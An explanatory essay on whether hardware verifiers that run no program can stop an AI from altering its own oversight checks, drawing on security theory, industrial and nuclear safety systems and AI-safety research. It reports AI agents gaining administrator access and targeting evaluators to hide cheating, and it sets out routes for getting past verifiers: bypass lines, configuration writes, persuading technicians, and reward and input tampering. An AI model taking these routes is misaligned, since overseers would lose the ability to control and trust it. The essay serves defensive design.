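# Whether an AI can be kept from altering a hardware verifier that runs no instructions

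## Processors, fixed circuits and what counts as writing

A hardware verifier is an electronic circuit that checks what another machine is about to do and either allows or blocks it. Many checking devices are computers that run programs, but a fixed-function verifier has no program and no instruction set, the list of operations that a program stored in memory can make a processor perform. Its wiring alone determines what it does. The simplest kind is a comparator, a circuit that compares an input with a reference value and outputs a result, usually pass or block.

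An AI runs on processors that execute instructions, and so does most of the software that monitors it. If the two share machines, the AI might in principle rewrite that software. Circuits with no program have drawn interest as a safeguard because they contain no software to rewrite. Critics reply that the AI will still influence such a circuit through the inputs it supplies. Others would rather restrict what the AI's own machine can reach, or rely on attestation, a signed report from hardware about the software it is running.

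OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's AI agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters in July 2026. The journalists Satter and Seetharaman report OpenAI's statement that agents had targeted the automated systems that evaluate its models, in an attempt to hide evidence of cheating. The targets were software, so the incident explains why people look for alternatives to software, but it doesn't show whether a circuit would have resisted tampering.

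Suppose an AI controls a pump and sets its speed by sending an 8-bit number, which is a whole number from 0 to 255. A comparator with a reference value of 100 sits between the AI and the pump. It passes the 101 commands from 0 to 100 to the motor and blocks the 155 higher ones.

### How data becomes behaviour in a processor

Almost every computer is a stored-program machine, an arrangement that the mathematician John von Neumann described in a draft report of June 1945. Memory is a row of numbered cells, each holding a pattern of bits that represents either an instruction or data. A register called the program counter holds the address of the next instruction. The processor fetches the instruction at that address, decodes it, carries it out and moves the counter on to the next cell, then repeats the cycle. A jump instruction puts a different address in the counter instead.

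The pump's limit could be a four-instruction program on such a machine. The first instruction loads the AI's command, the second compares it with the number in cell 500, the third jumps to a "blocked" routine if the command is larger, and the fourth sends the command to the pump. Cell 500 contains 100. If that number is changed to 255, the check still runs but blocks nothing. Replacing the jump with a do-nothing instruction has the same result. If the program counter starts at the fourth instruction, the check never runs. Each of these changes alters a few bits in memory and leaves the machine's physical circuitry unchanged.

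A memory cell does not mark its contents as a number or an instruction. The processor treats the bits 01100100 as the number 100 when an instruction fetches them for a comparison, and as an operation when the program counter reaches their address. Data written to memory can therefore determine what the processor does. This can be a weakness, but installing any program depends on it, because the program is first written to memory as data and the processor then jumps to it.

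The Harvard architecture gives instructions and data separate access paths, and modern processors can mark regions of memory as non-executable or non-writable. These barriers help a good deal against accidents and against intruders with few privileges. But on a general-purpose machine, some software must be able to load programs and set these marks, and whoever controls that software controls the rest of the machine. Data can also change what a processor does without changing any instructions. In the pump program, the command determines which way the jump goes, and an interpreter, a program that executes other programs, treats as instructions what the processor handles as data.

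### Circuits that run no program

The comparator needs no program counter and no memory. It can be pure combinational logic, which means circuitry whose output depends only on its present inputs. Label the eight bits of the command from b7, worth 128, down to b0, worth 1. The number 100 is 64 + 32 + 4, and working down from the largest bit gives the whole rule:

block = b7 OR (b6 AND b5 AND (b4 OR b3 OR (b2 AND (b1 OR b0))))

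An 8-bit command is too big if its 128 bit is on. Otherwise, it exceeds 100 only if the 64 and 32 bits are both on and either the 16 bit is on, the 8 bit is on, or the 4 bit is on together with the 2 bit or the 1 bit. A command of 100 passes because its 2 and 1 bits are both off, but 101 fails because its 1 bit is on. This check takes seven two-input gates. Their arrangement encodes the value 100, so no memory cell or register holds it. An engineer can test the logic completely by trying all 256 inputs.

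Some checks depend on earlier commands. Suppose the pump tolerates a short burst above speed 80 but not a long run. A second circuit could count consecutive commands above 80, up to three, and hold the count in two bits of storage. While the count is three, the circuit blocks any further command above 80. A command of 80 or less resets the count to zero. This circuit is a finite-state machine, which means it has a limited number of internal states, and its present state and input together determine its output and next state. With four states and 256 possible inputs, its full behaviour fits in a table of 1,024 rows, few enough to test completely. The circuit still has no program, because the wiring embodies the table, but unlike the plain comparator it retains information from one command to the next.

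A processor is also a finite-state machine, because its memory is finite. Its gates are usually as fixed as the comparator's, and installing a program doesn't rewire them. The two differ in how much state they store and how much that state determines what they do. Two bits give four states, while a kilobyte gives 2 to the power of 8,192, and a processor's wiring uses part of that state to select what the machine does next. The lack of an instruction set is therefore a less sharp distinction than it first seems. A comparator that keeps its 100 in a rewritable register runs no instructions, yet anyone who can write to the register can choose among 256 different comparators.

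Whether a circuit can be altered also depends on how it was made. A chip factory makes a fixed circuit by laying down transistors and metal connections in a set pattern, which ordinary signals on the chip's pins cannot change. An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) leaves the factory as a grid of small lookup tables joined by switchable connections, and a configuration loaded afterwards determines which circuit it becomes. A lookup table with four inputs holds 16 bits, which can express any of 65,536 logical functions. An FPGA with the pump comparator loaded into it has no program counter and executes no instructions, but its circuit stays the same only as long as its configuration does.

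The same limit of 100 can therefore take several physical forms:

| How the limit is built | Runs instructions? | What must change before 150 can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Program on the AI's own processor | Yes | One memory cell or one instruction |
| Comparator loaded into an FPGA | No | The configuration |
| Fixed circuit with its reference value in a register | No | The register |
| Fixed circuit with its reference value in the gates | No | The chip itself |

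Three of the four have no instruction set, but two of those three include a part designed to accept new contents. Showing that a verifier runs no instructions therefore doesn't show that the AI can't alter it.

### Three things that writing can mean

People who disagree about whether an AI can write to a circuit like this are often using "write" for different events.

One is a change to the circuit or its reference value. Its sign is that the same command later gets a different verdict for a reason outside the design, as when the comparator blocks 150 on Monday and passes it on Tuesday. This happened to the software version when cell 500 came to hold 255. Changing the comparator that has its limit built into the gates would require physically altering or replacing the chip.

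Writing can also mean changing the verifier's stored state. The plain comparator has no stored state, but the burst counter does, and the AI changes it through ordinary use. After three commands of 90, the count stands at three, and the counter blocks a fourth 90 although it let the first through. The stored count has changed, but the circuit's table of behaviour is the same as on the day of manufacture. Whether this is harmless depends on whether the designer checked every state the AI can bring about, which is easy with four states but quickly gets hard as the number grows. A "write path" is any route by which the AI can change the verifier's circuit, reference value or stored state.

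The remaining meaning is that the AI determines the verdict. If it sends 90, the verdict is pass, and if it sends 150, the verdict is block, so an AI that knows the limit can choose either result. This is influence, which includes any effect of the AI's choices on the verdict. Engineers can't remove it and still have a verifier, because a comparator whose verdict did not depend on the command would have to pass everything or block everything.

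The disagreement over fixed circuits is largely about which of these meanings is intended. Defenders of the circuit usually mean changes to the wiring and the reference value, while critics often mean control over the verdict. The critics are right almost by definition in their sense, and the defenders can still be right in theirs. It remains unclear whether control over the verdict gets the AI anything worth having when the only commands that reach the pump are ones a person decided to allow. Sometimes it might, because a pump that tolerates speed 100 for an hour may not survive it for a week, and the comparator passes every one of those commands correctly.

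Bypassing the comparator is a separate problem from altering it and involves no writing. If the pump has a second control line, perhaps for maintenance, and the AI can reach it, even a perfect comparator won't prevent the AI from controlling the pump through that line.

### What a checker has to satisfy

In computer security, this sort of component has been called a reference monitor for more than half a century. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* defines it as the mechanism that enforces a system's access rules. It authorises requests from subjects, such as users or running programs, to perform operations on objects, such as files. In the pump example, the AI is the subject, the pump is the object and each speed command is a request.

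Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, set three requirements for a monitor that checks requests. It must be tamper-proof, it must check every request, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely. Anderson was writing about computers shared by many users, where the monitor would be partly software. The size requirement was the hardest for large operating systems to meet.

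Seven gates meet the smallness requirement about as well as anything could, at least for a rule this simple. Being tamper-proof corresponds to having no write path, but a verifier with stored state has to let ordinary inputs update that state, so the protection must cover every change the design does not intend. The verifier is always invoked if the only line to the motor runs through it, which the circuit's internal design cannot ensure. None of the three requirements forbids the subject from affecting the decision, and such a ban would make little sense for a mechanism that has to grant some requests and refuse others.

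A verifier can satisfy Anderson's list and still be a poor check because of where its rule came from or who is in charge of it. IEEE 1012, an engineering standard, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence between those who build a system and those who verify it. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) adapt these distinctions to software that AI agents both write and test, replacing financial independence with incentive independence. Their paper is about code, but the distinctions apply well enough to circuits.

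Technical independence, in their version, means that the verifier does not share the builder's conversation, reasoning or working files, and may use a different model. A separate chip has part of this independence, since it shares no memory with the AI, but the two can still rely on the same faulty source. Suppose the pump's true safe limit is 80, but the manufacturer's data sheet wrongly gives it as 100. If the AI plans from that sheet and the engineer wires the comparator from it, both will use the same wrong limit.

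Sion and April tested how much it helps to separate the verifier from the builder, using three small software services containing 46 deliberately planted faults. A verifier working in a fresh context caught more of the faults than the builder's own tests did. Using a model from another provider as the verifier did not improve detection further. This is one modest study of software testing, so it can't settle much about hardware, but it suggests that what a checker inherits from the builder can matter more than whether the two are different kinds of system.

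Managerial independence requires that the process running the builder does not invoke, configure or terminate the verifier. A comparator on the pump's only control line can meet this requirement if the AI cannot cut the comparator's power, load its reference value or order its replacement. An AI that schedules the plant's maintenance might be able to order the replacement without sending the circuit any signal.

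A verifier has incentive independence if its objective is not tied to the builder's success. A verifier rewarded whenever the software ships lacks it, because it has the same incentive as the agent that wrote the software. A comparator has no objective, so the circuit trivially meets this condition. But people with their own objectives chose the number 100, and a plant manager whose bonus depends on the volume pumped has a reason to prefer 120.

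## The case that a fixed circuit cannot be rewritten

To rewrite a checker, an attacker needs a part that can hold a different value and a signal path to that part. Software on the AI's own machine provides both, but the pump comparator has no program memory, and its reference value of 100 is built into its gates. The AI's eight command wires end at gate inputs, so no command can act as an address, and no wire leads to the reference value. The AI can send its 256 possible commands in any order, for any length of time, and the comparator will still block a command of 150.

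This reasoning appeals mainly because it doesn't depend on how capable the AI is. Confidence in software often rests on nobody having found a flaw yet, and a better attacker might find one. But one person can check every part of a circuit with seven gates and eight input wires in an afternoon. Once an engineer has tried all 256 possible inputs, even a more capable attacker can't find an untested one that does something unexpected.

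The claim covers only digital signals on the wires in the design, not heat, power disturbances or faults. The AI can still influence the verdict in ordinary ways. The claim also doesn't apply to hardware in general, although people who favour hardware checks sometimes talk as if moving the check to a separate box were enough.

### Safety systems in plants and reactors

In June and August 2017, attackers used malware named TRITON against the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. Such controllers shut a plant down in an emergency, and these were programmable and reachable over a network. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the attackers moved through the company's networks to the safety system and altered the controllers' firmware in memory, which gave them complete remote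 control of the devices. Bugs in the malware caused an anomaly that several controllers detected, and the plant shut down safely. Better-written malware might have gone unnoticed. The attackers were people, but any software that reached the same network could take the same path.

The official advice afterwards was largely about physical barriers. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) told operators never to leave the controllers in "Program" mode, the key-switch position for loading new logic, and to remove the key. The FBI later recommended regular audits of those keys, an alarm whenever a switch is in the program position, and a one-way link for any application that needs the safety system's data. These measures are sensible for a rewritable device and work as long as people keep following them. A limit built into gates needs no key because the circuit has no programming mode to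 lock. The drawback is that somebody has to replace the chip when the plant legitimately needs a new limit.

Nuclear engineers have built checkers much more like the pump comparator. One is NuScale's reactor protection platform, assessed in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of New Reactors*. The platform uses no software or microprocessors in operation. Each safety module converts a sensor reading into engineering units, runs a fixed algorithm on it, and compares the result with a setpoint to determine whether to trip (start a shutdown). Three copies of this logic, each with its own gates, run in parallel inside an FPGA.

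The module stores its setpoints in a memory chip and copies them into registers at startup. While the module is in service, its logic doesn't read the memory again. A maintenance workstation, which does run software, can write new setpoints to the memory only after someone has thrown an out-of-service switch on the module. A second switch on the module's front then loads them into the logic. Some parameters stay locked until a technician pulls the module out of its chassis. Throwing the out-of-service switch also raises an alarm and forces the module's safety function into "trip" or "bypass", so a module cannot protect the reactor and accept new setpoints at the same time.

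This platform has a write path, but a person has to close the circuit by hand. An AI that took over the workstation could change a setpoint only while a technician had the module out of service. It might still manage this by giving the technician a plausible reason to throw the switch.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation pushed a reactor design in a similar direction. It had significant concerns about the control systems of EDF and AREVA's UK EPR reactor. The companies responded partly by lowering the reliability they claimed for the computer-based systems, adding a "Non-Computerised Safety System" and making network communication from the main protection system one-way. The regulator also wanted them to justify the few hardwired links that still led into the protection system and to demonstrate that the backup really differed from the computers it backed up.

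Some systems of this kind can be altered. In *Development, Application and Licensing of FPGA Based Safety Systems*, Tuite and Carvajal describe a Westinghouse platform installed at the Wolf Creek plant in the US and two sites in China, and write that FPGA designs need no operating system or instruction set. But Nuclear Engineering International, reporting the NRC's approval of a rival platform from Framatome, describes its FPGAs as reprogrammable chips. The NRC's criteria for the NuScale platform were independence, redundancy, predictability and diversity, which help mainly against accidents. Nuclear practice is good evidence that engineers can build and license checkers that run no instructions, but much weaker evidence of how those checkers would hold up against something trying to defeat them.

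### Pre-wired actions for an AI

*Amygdalic Decision Architecture for Embedded AI Systems* (Sudhakar, 2026) applies the idea directly to an AI. It is a preprint posted in March 2026 by an independent researcher. The design is at what the preprint calls "pre-prototype stage", so there are no experimental results, but the preprint gives a definite architecture and a short proof. The proof is worth following closely because it is about as clean as this kind of argument gets.

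One proposed use is a factory inspection station with four possible actions: pass the part, reject it, flag it for a human or halt the line. A camera image goes to a grid of small neural networks, each of which classifies one thing, such as the type of object or the quality of the lighting. Each network gives a probability for each of its classes. The system keeps only the most probable class, encodes it as an 8-bit number and sends it over a serial link to an FPGA. If classes tie, the system picks the one with the lowest number.

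The FPGA holds a lookup table. A fixed order of priority settles conflicts between the networks, and the table then gives one action for the result. Listing every combination of classes would be hopeless for a large grid, so the engineer enters only the combinations that matter. All the others lead to a default, typically doing nothing or calling a human. The FPGA's output pins run straight to the circuits that drive the machinery, with one pre-wired signal for each action. In Sudhakar's notation, π is the priority rule, f is the table, O is the set of pre-wired actions, and the whole circuit is the function

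A = f ∘ π

which means "apply the priority rule, then look up the answer".

According to Proposition 1 of the preprint, the output is a member of O for any image and any state of the neural networks, even if they are badly trained, fooled by an adversarial image or thoroughly corrupted. The proof is that every signal path from the AI chip to the machinery passes through the table, and the table gives exactly one member of O for every combination of classes, either from an explicit entry or from the default. Nothing outside O can therefore reach the machinery. An attacker who replaced all the networks at the inspection station could make it pass cracked parts, but couldn't make the conveyor run at triple speed, because no wire carries that command.

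Sudhakar's proof relies on three assumptions:

- A1: the FPGA's logic works correctly, with no flipped bits or failed gates.
- A2: the serial link delivers the class numbers without corruption.
- A3: the driver circuits respond correctly to the FPGA.

Sudhakar leaves to future work the analysis of faults that would break the proposition's assumptions. A2 looks stronger than the proposition needs. If the link garbles a number, the table still returns some member of O, as long as the default covers every possible bit pattern, not just the valid class numbers. The station may then take the wrong action, which is consistent with the proposition.

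A more serious gap is that none of the assumptions mentions the FPGA's configuration. An FPGA that has received a new configuration works perfectly as a different circuit, with no flipped bits or failed gates. Proposition 1 therefore needs the further premise that the AI chip has no path to the configuration. Sudhakar evidently intends something like this, since in the preprint the circuit stays "fixed and certified" while the neural networks receive updates. The premise is easy to add to the proof, but the actual board still has to be made to satisfy it. The sketch also contains a slip that a prototype would have exposed. An 8-bit number has only 256 values, too few for the 500 types of object that one of the example networks distinguishes.

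According to the preprint, the proposition does not guarantee that the networks are accurate. If they misidentify something, the circuit will "correctly select the option corresponding to the misclassified percept", which may not suit the situation. Keeping only the top class makes this worse, because a network that gives that class a probability of 51% sends the same number as one that gives it 100%. Sudhakar suggests giving each network an "uncertain" class that leads to the default action. That would help when an uncorrupted network is uncertain, but a corrupted network would not use the class.

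Unlike the pump comparator, which receives a proposed command and can block it, Sudhakar's circuit receives a description of the world and selects the action itself, so the AI never proposes one. Its protection therefore comes entirely from the list of actions it can select. In a drone example, Sudhakar chains four such circuits, from assessing a target to choosing a strike, and argues that a forbidden engagement is "an option the circuit does not contain". That works for actions that are always forbidden. But striking is on the list, and whether a particular strike is lawful depends on what the drone is looking at, which the neural networks determine.

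BRIK64 is marketing a more general device. Its web page *Hardware that says no*, which labels the product a concept, describes a coprocessor that sits between an AI accelerator and the host computer's input and output. It would output ALLOW or BLOCK for every action the AI proposes. The company's *A $10 Chip That Makes AI Harm Impossible* (2026) adds that the chip has no instruction pointer (program counter) and fetches no code from memory. So far, BRIK64 offers only software that applies similar rules. Its roadmap puts an FPGA version 12 to 18 months away and a dedicated chip 24 to 36 months away.

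The title of that blog post goes well beyond the company's own threat model. According to BRIK64, the device would protect against AI models that are compromised, misaligned or "jailbroken" (talked out of their restrictions), but not against a compromised host operating system or a malicious person with physical access. Excluding the operating system leaves a large gap, because an AI that gained administrator access to the chip's host, as OpenAI's agents did on a research cluster, would fall outside the threat model. The specifications also list storage for 256 policy circuits and "hot-swap" policy updates, with a fresh certification at each swap. These updates are a write path, even though the chip has no instruction pointer. The company's claim that nobody can hack the chip from software holds only if no software can trigger an update or defeat the certification.

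### How far testing goes

Trying all 256 of the pump comparator's possible inputs takes about a quarter of a microsecond at a billion tests a second. The result is conclusive only if the circuit has no memory, since a circuit with a hidden counter could respond correctly to the first thousand commands and differently afterwards. The engineer has to rule out memory by inspecting the design and the chip.

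Each additional input bit doubles the time needed to test every input. At a billion tests per second, a 32-bit input has about 4.3 billion values and takes 4.3 seconds. A 64-bit input has about 18 billion billion values and takes roughly 585 years. A comparator that checks a 32-bit command against a 32-bit reference value in a register already has 64 bits of input. A million testers working in parallel would cut the 585 years to about five hours, but they would need around ten quadrillion years for 128 bits. Sudhakar's grid has the same problem, because fifty networks with five classes each can produce about 9 × 10³⁴ combinations.

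So larger circuits need a proof, and the proof for a comparator is short. The circuit compares two numbers one bit at a time, starting with the most significant bit, and tracks whether the command is already larger, already smaller, or equal so far. At each step, a small cell takes the current status and the next bit of each number, and passes on the new status. With three statuses and four possible pairs of bits, the cell has only 12 cases, which can be checked by eye. If the cell is correct and the status is right after some number of bits, it will be right after one more. A chain of 32 identical cells therefore gives the right answer for all 18 billion billion inputs, without anyone having to test each one.

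The regular structure of a comparator makes this easy. A lookup table of unrelated entries has no repeating cell, so someone has to justify each entry separately. Proposition 1 requires only that every answer in such a table belong to O, which is a much weaker condition than correctness, and the default ensures that it is met without a search.

### Proving that there is no write path

Knowing that every verdict is correct today doesn't show that the AI can't change tomorrow's verdicts. That is a claim about histories: whatever the AI has sent so far, the checker behaves as if it had sent nothing. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced the standard way of stating it, which they called non-interference. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, restates their definition for a machine that has states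 and outputs and that several parties can act on. The machine is secure if, for every sequence of actions α and every final test a,

output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α, dom(a))), a)

Here s₀ is the starting state, and "run" gives the state the machine reaches after a sequence of actions. dom(a) is the party that performs the test, and "purge" deletes from the sequence every action by parties that are supposed to have no effect on the tester. The equation means that the tester gets the same output with or without those actions.

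In the pump example, the tester is an engineer who sends a command and reads the verdict, and the AI should have no effect on that verdict. With the limit in the gates, the engineer's test of 150 gives "block" whatever actions came before, because the circuit has no state for them to change. If the limit is instead in a register that the AI can write to, the AI can write 255, and the engineer's test of 150 then passes. Without the AI's write, 150 would be blocked, so this single action is enough to refute non-interference.

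With the burst counter, the engineer's own test of 90 fails after the AI has sent three 90s. By the definition, the AI has interfered, even though the circuit is working as its designer intended. The designer has to declare the count a permitted effect and prove non-interference for everything else. That is reasonable, but a proof can't check the designer's judgement about which effects to permit.

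The AI can send commands in sequences of any length, so testing can't cover them all. Goguen and Meseguer's "unwinding theorem" reduces the claim to conditions on single steps. Suppose a version of the comparator keeps its limit in an 8-bit register that only the engineer may load, and count two states as alike to the engineer if the register holds the same number in both. Rushby proves that the machine is secure if it meets three conditions: two alike states give the same output to the same test, any action applied to two alike states leaves them alike, and no action by the AI changes how the state looks to the engineer. Checking the last condition for this register takes 65,536 single steps (256 possible contents times 256 possible commands), and if none of them changes the register, no sequence of the AI's commands can change it.

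Rushby himself was interested in a harder requirement, which suits a verifier well. The AI must be able to affect the motor, but only through the comparator. Ordinary non-interference can't express this, because it either forbids an effect or allows it by any route. Rushby's example is an encryption unit in which message bodies must go through the encryption device, headers take a separate bypass, and nothing may cross by a third route. Under the modified definition, an action on the input side may affect the output side only if a permitted component acts in between. In the pump, a forgotten maintenance line to the motor would violate this definition, so an engineer can use it to prove that the monitor checks every request, as Anderson demanded. As Rushby notes, specifying what the permitted components must do is a separate problem; a comparator that passed everything would still satisfy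 the definition.

All of this reasoning is about a model of the system. Purdue University's *Noninterference*, a set of lecture slides on the 1982 paper, lists among the model's implicit assumptions that information enters the system through commands. A dip in the supply voltage isn't a command, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) set out an older approach, now called the Biba model, which assigns every subject and object a level of trust, called its integrity level. Under the model's strict policy, a subject may read only objects at its own level or above and may modify only objects at its own level or below. Each time a subject passes information from one object to another, the level stays the same or falls, so the last object in a chain can't have a higher level than the first. If the reference value has a high level and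 the AI's data a low one, no chain of subjects can carry that data into the reference value.

The strict policy is a poor fit for a verifier, because the comparator deserves a high integrity level but must read commands from a low-level AI, which the policy forbids. Under the "low-water mark" policy, which the report also describes, the comparator could read a command but would immediately drop to the AI's level and lose the right to control the pump. The looser "ring" policy fits better. It lets a subject read anything, forbids writing upwards, and leaves each subject to validate what it reads, which is a comparator's job. The report defines integrity as consistent behaviour by some standard, without judging the standard itself, so a comparator wired to the wrong limit can have perfect integrity.

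Integrity levels and non-interference say what to prove about a design, and an engineer still needs a way to check actual gates. Tiwari, Wassel and colleagues (2009), in *Complete Information Flow Tracking from the Gates Up*, provided one. They give every wire a companion bit that is 1 if untrusted data can affect the wire's value and 0 if it can't. Earlier methods marked a result as untrusted whenever any of its inputs was. Tiwari and colleagues noticed that this is too pessimistic. If one input of an AND gate is a trusted 0, the output is 0 whatever the other input does, so the output deserves trust. If the trusted input is 1, the output simply copies the untrusted one. With inputs a and b, and companion bits aₜ and bₜ, the rule works out as

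outputₜ = (a AND bₜ) OR (b AND aₜ) OR (aₜ AND bₜ)

Other gates have similar rules, and an engineer connects the tracking circuits in the same pattern as the gates they follow.

For the pump comparator, the method marks the verdict as untrusted because all eight command bits are untrusted. This is expected, since the AI's command influences the verdict. For the register version, suppose a selector in front of the register either feeds back the old limit or lets in a new number from a shared data line, and a key switch controls the selector. With the key off, the control signal is trusted and selects the old, trusted limit, so the tracking rule marks the register's next value as trusted even if the AI is flooding the data line. If the selector is instead connected to a signal that the AI controls, the mark changes to untrusted, and the designer finds the write path before anyone has made a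 chip.

UC Santa Barbara's *Understanding Information Flow in Real Hardware with GLIFT*, from the same research group, explains that designers can give the tracking signals to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. The solver searches for an input that would mark the register as untrusted while the key is off. If it proves that none exists, the result covers every input without anyone testing them one by one. The tracking errs toward false alarms. When Tiwari and colleagues built it for a selector out of separate gates, it sometimes reported an influence that couldn't occur, because it allowed for two internal wires both being 1, which the wiring prevents, but it never missed a real influence. The method covers only digital signals, and the paper excludes physical attacks, untrustworthy components, and leaks through power use or radio emissions.

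Tiwari and colleagues then built a complete processor with this tracking, and its design both supports and complicates the case for circuits without instructions. On an ordinary processor, the tracking becomes useless once a program makes a jump that depends on untrusted data, because the program counter and everything that later instructions might write then count as untrusted. Their processor therefore has no conditional jumps. Each instruction runs every time, and a separate bit controls whether its result takes effect. Loops run a fixed number of times, and programs can't compute arbitrary memory addresses. The tracking logic made the processor about 70% larger and lowered its top speed from 131 to 129 megahertz.

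This machine has 769 bits of state, so a full table of its behaviour would need about 2⁷⁶⁹ rows, yet the tracking follows every digital flow through it. The machine also has an instruction set and runs programs, including encryption. This conflicts with Sudhakar's blanket statement that software constraints "cannot be formally verified". The proof was possible because the design strictly limited how data could affect the machine's control. The simplest way to get such a limit is to leave out instructions altogether. Tiwari and colleagues got it while keeping a restricted set of instructions, but ordinary programs won't run on their machine.

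## The case that an AI influences any verifier it feeds

Proving that the AI can't rewrite the pump comparator places no limit on the commands it sends, and critics of fixed circuits think the commands are where the trouble lies. Their central argument is short. Write the verdict as

V = f(x, r)

where x is the input the AI chooses, r is the reference value, and f is whatever the wiring computes. Suppose an engineer wants the AI to have no effect on V. Then, for a given r, f(x, r) must equal f(x′, r) for every pair of inputs x and x′, because otherwise the AI could change the verdict by sending one instead of the other. But a function that gives the same result for every x is constant in x, so it checks nothing.

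Engineers can prove non-interference from the AI to the reference value, but the AI can influence the verdict of any useful verifier. Like the case for fixed circuits, this argument doesn't depend on how capable the AI is. It also applies whether f is seven gates or a million lines of code.

Security researchers have found the same problem in ordinary software. *Nonmalleable Information Flow* (2017) points out that a password checker has to be trustworthy even though it must act on whatever an attacker types. In this field, "endorsement" means treating information as more trustworthy than whatever influenced it. *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (2011) describes a program that receives a time from an untrusted requester, checks that the time is in the past, and only then endorses it. The comparator does much the same with speeds. *Demystifying Information Flow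 Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm* (Kanniwadi and Myers, 2026) calls non-interference the "E. coli" of such security properties because researchers have studied it heavily and it is too simple for real systems.

If the verdict can't be independent of the AI, the engineer has to promise something else. *Unifying Facets of Information Integrity* (Birgisson, Russo and Sabelfeld) distinguishes two meanings of integrity. The first is that trusted output is independent of untrusted input, and the second is that some stated condition always holds. For the comparator, the engineer can promise only the second, in this case that the number reaching the motor is never above 100.

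*PUDA* (2026) describes a laboratory system with a similar division, built in software. AI agents choose from a list of named commands and supply the parameters, but they can't rewrite the code that drives the instruments during an experiment. The system can check that a command exists and has the right structure before sending it. It leaves device-specific limits to the drivers, interlocks, lab procedures or human reviewers, since a well-formed command to heat a reactor may still be unsafe.

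### How much choice the comparator leaves

The pump comparator permits 101 values, which leaves the AI log₂ 101, or about 6.7, bits of choice in each permitted command. Without the comparator, the AI would have 8 bits, so by this count the circuit removes only about 1.3. Lowering the limit from 100 to 50 would remove about one more bit.

Clarkson and Schneider, in *Quantification of Integrity*, give this kind of count a general form. They define "contamination" as the amount of information someone can learn about untrusted inputs by observing the trusted inputs and outputs:

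C = I(untrusted input, trusted output | trusted input)

Here I is mutual information, a standard measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If a circuit combines a random untrusted bit with a trusted bit by exclusive-or (output 1 when the two differ), anyone who knows the trusted bit and the output can work out the untrusted one, so the contamination is 1 bit. In the pump, the trusted input is the limit and the trusted output is what reaches the motor. The motor receives one of 101 possible speeds, or nothing if the comparator blocks the command. The AI can therefore contaminate the output by at most log₂ 102 bits, which still rounds to 6.7.

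This number is a poor guide to danger. Clarkson and Schneider say explicitly that contamination measures how much untrusted information is present, regardless of how it is used. In a medical example, Sudhakar lists five pre-wired actions: alert a physician, administer A, administer B, escalate, or do nothing. That is only 2.3 bits of choice, far less than the pump allows, but choosing B for a patient who needed A could be fatal. An AI that can choose among 101 harmless speeds is less worrying than one that can choose between two drugs. People are protected by somebody's judgment that every permitted option is acceptable, and the bit count doesn't measure how good that judgment was.

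The number of permitted sequences also multiplies with each command. Ten commands can form 101¹⁰, or about 10²⁰, of them, and a comparator without memory passes them all. One alternates between 0 and 100, which might wear out a pump that runs without trouble at either speed. The designer could add a register that holds the last speed sent to the motor and block any change of more than 10. The AI would then have at most 21 permitted speeds at each step, or 4.4 bits. An engineer could still test all 25,856 combinations of 101 stored speeds and 256 commands. But the AI would now set the circuit's stored state through ordinary use, and a slower swing between 0 and 100 would still pass.

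A permitted value can also do harm because of how the AI chose it. Kanniwadi and Myers describe a sealed-bid auction in which a faulty program lets Bob set his bid to Alice's plus one, although he can't see hers. Bob's bid is an ordinary number, so a comparator that checked it against a maximum would pass it. Checking the value alone can't reveal that it depends on Alice's bid.

The same paper offers a better way to state what a check achieves, borrowed from cryptography. It compares the real system with a simpler "ideal" one in which the attacker has less power. The real system is as good as the ideal one if

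for every attack on the real system, some attack on the ideal system produces the same behaviour.

For the pump, the ideal system could be a dial with 101 speeds and a "send nothing" position. Turning that dial would let the AI do anything to the motor that it can do by sending 256 different commands through the comparator. The 155 blocked commands gain it nothing, however capable it is. Kanniwadi and Myers gave a computer-checked proof of a comparable result for programs in a small language of their own. If a program follows their rules, a powerful attacker gains nothing over a weaker one who can interfere only at the points of endorsement or deliberate release.

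 The plant's owner still has to decide whether to hand the AI that dial for as long as it likes.

### Changing the check or changing its input

A command to a motor can't be false, because the motor gets whatever value the AI sends. But many verifiers check a description, such as a temperature reading, a photograph or a report that a job is finished, and an AI may gain by making the description false.

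Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, draw the relevant distinction. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to maximise a numerical reward, which a piece of software called the reward function computes from observations. An agent tampers with the reward function if it improperly changes that software or the feedback that trains it. It tampers with the function's input if it corrupts the information the function receives about the world. In the terms used for the comparator, the verdict becomes

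V = f(o(s), r)

where s is the actual state of the world and o is the link that turns it into an input, such as a camera and its surroundings. Tampering with the function changes f or r, while tampering with the input changes o.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate both with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. In one version, two floor tiles set whether rocks and diamonds each earn +1 or −1, and the agent can flip these values by standing on the tiles. The best plan for an ordinary reward-maximising agent is to set both values to +1 and deliver everything. In another version, the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the agent's view of the four-square goal area. Certain tiles add a fake diamond or rock to that view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. The best plan is to fill the view with fake diamonds and go to the goal area. Building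 the reward values into gates would stop the agent from flipping them, but the agent could still add fake diamonds to its view.

A read-only comparator has the same limitation, which is also why exhaustive testing reassures people more than it should. Although an engineer can try every bit pattern that could reach the comparator, nobody can try every scene that could appear in front of a camera. Everitt and colleagues note that when an agent puts a picture in front of a camera, the camera isn't broken and still shows whatever is in front of it. A test of its electronics would therefore find nothing wrong.

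They also doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process will work indefinitely against more capable agents, and would rather design agents that have no incentive to tamper. One such design bases the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. The reward function must then interpret those beliefs, which is far beyond what a comparator can do. Their analysis concerns agents that maximise reward, and a comparator's verdict need not be a reward. But an AI pursuing some other goal has a similar reason to corrupt the input whenever a "block" verdict would obstruct that goal.

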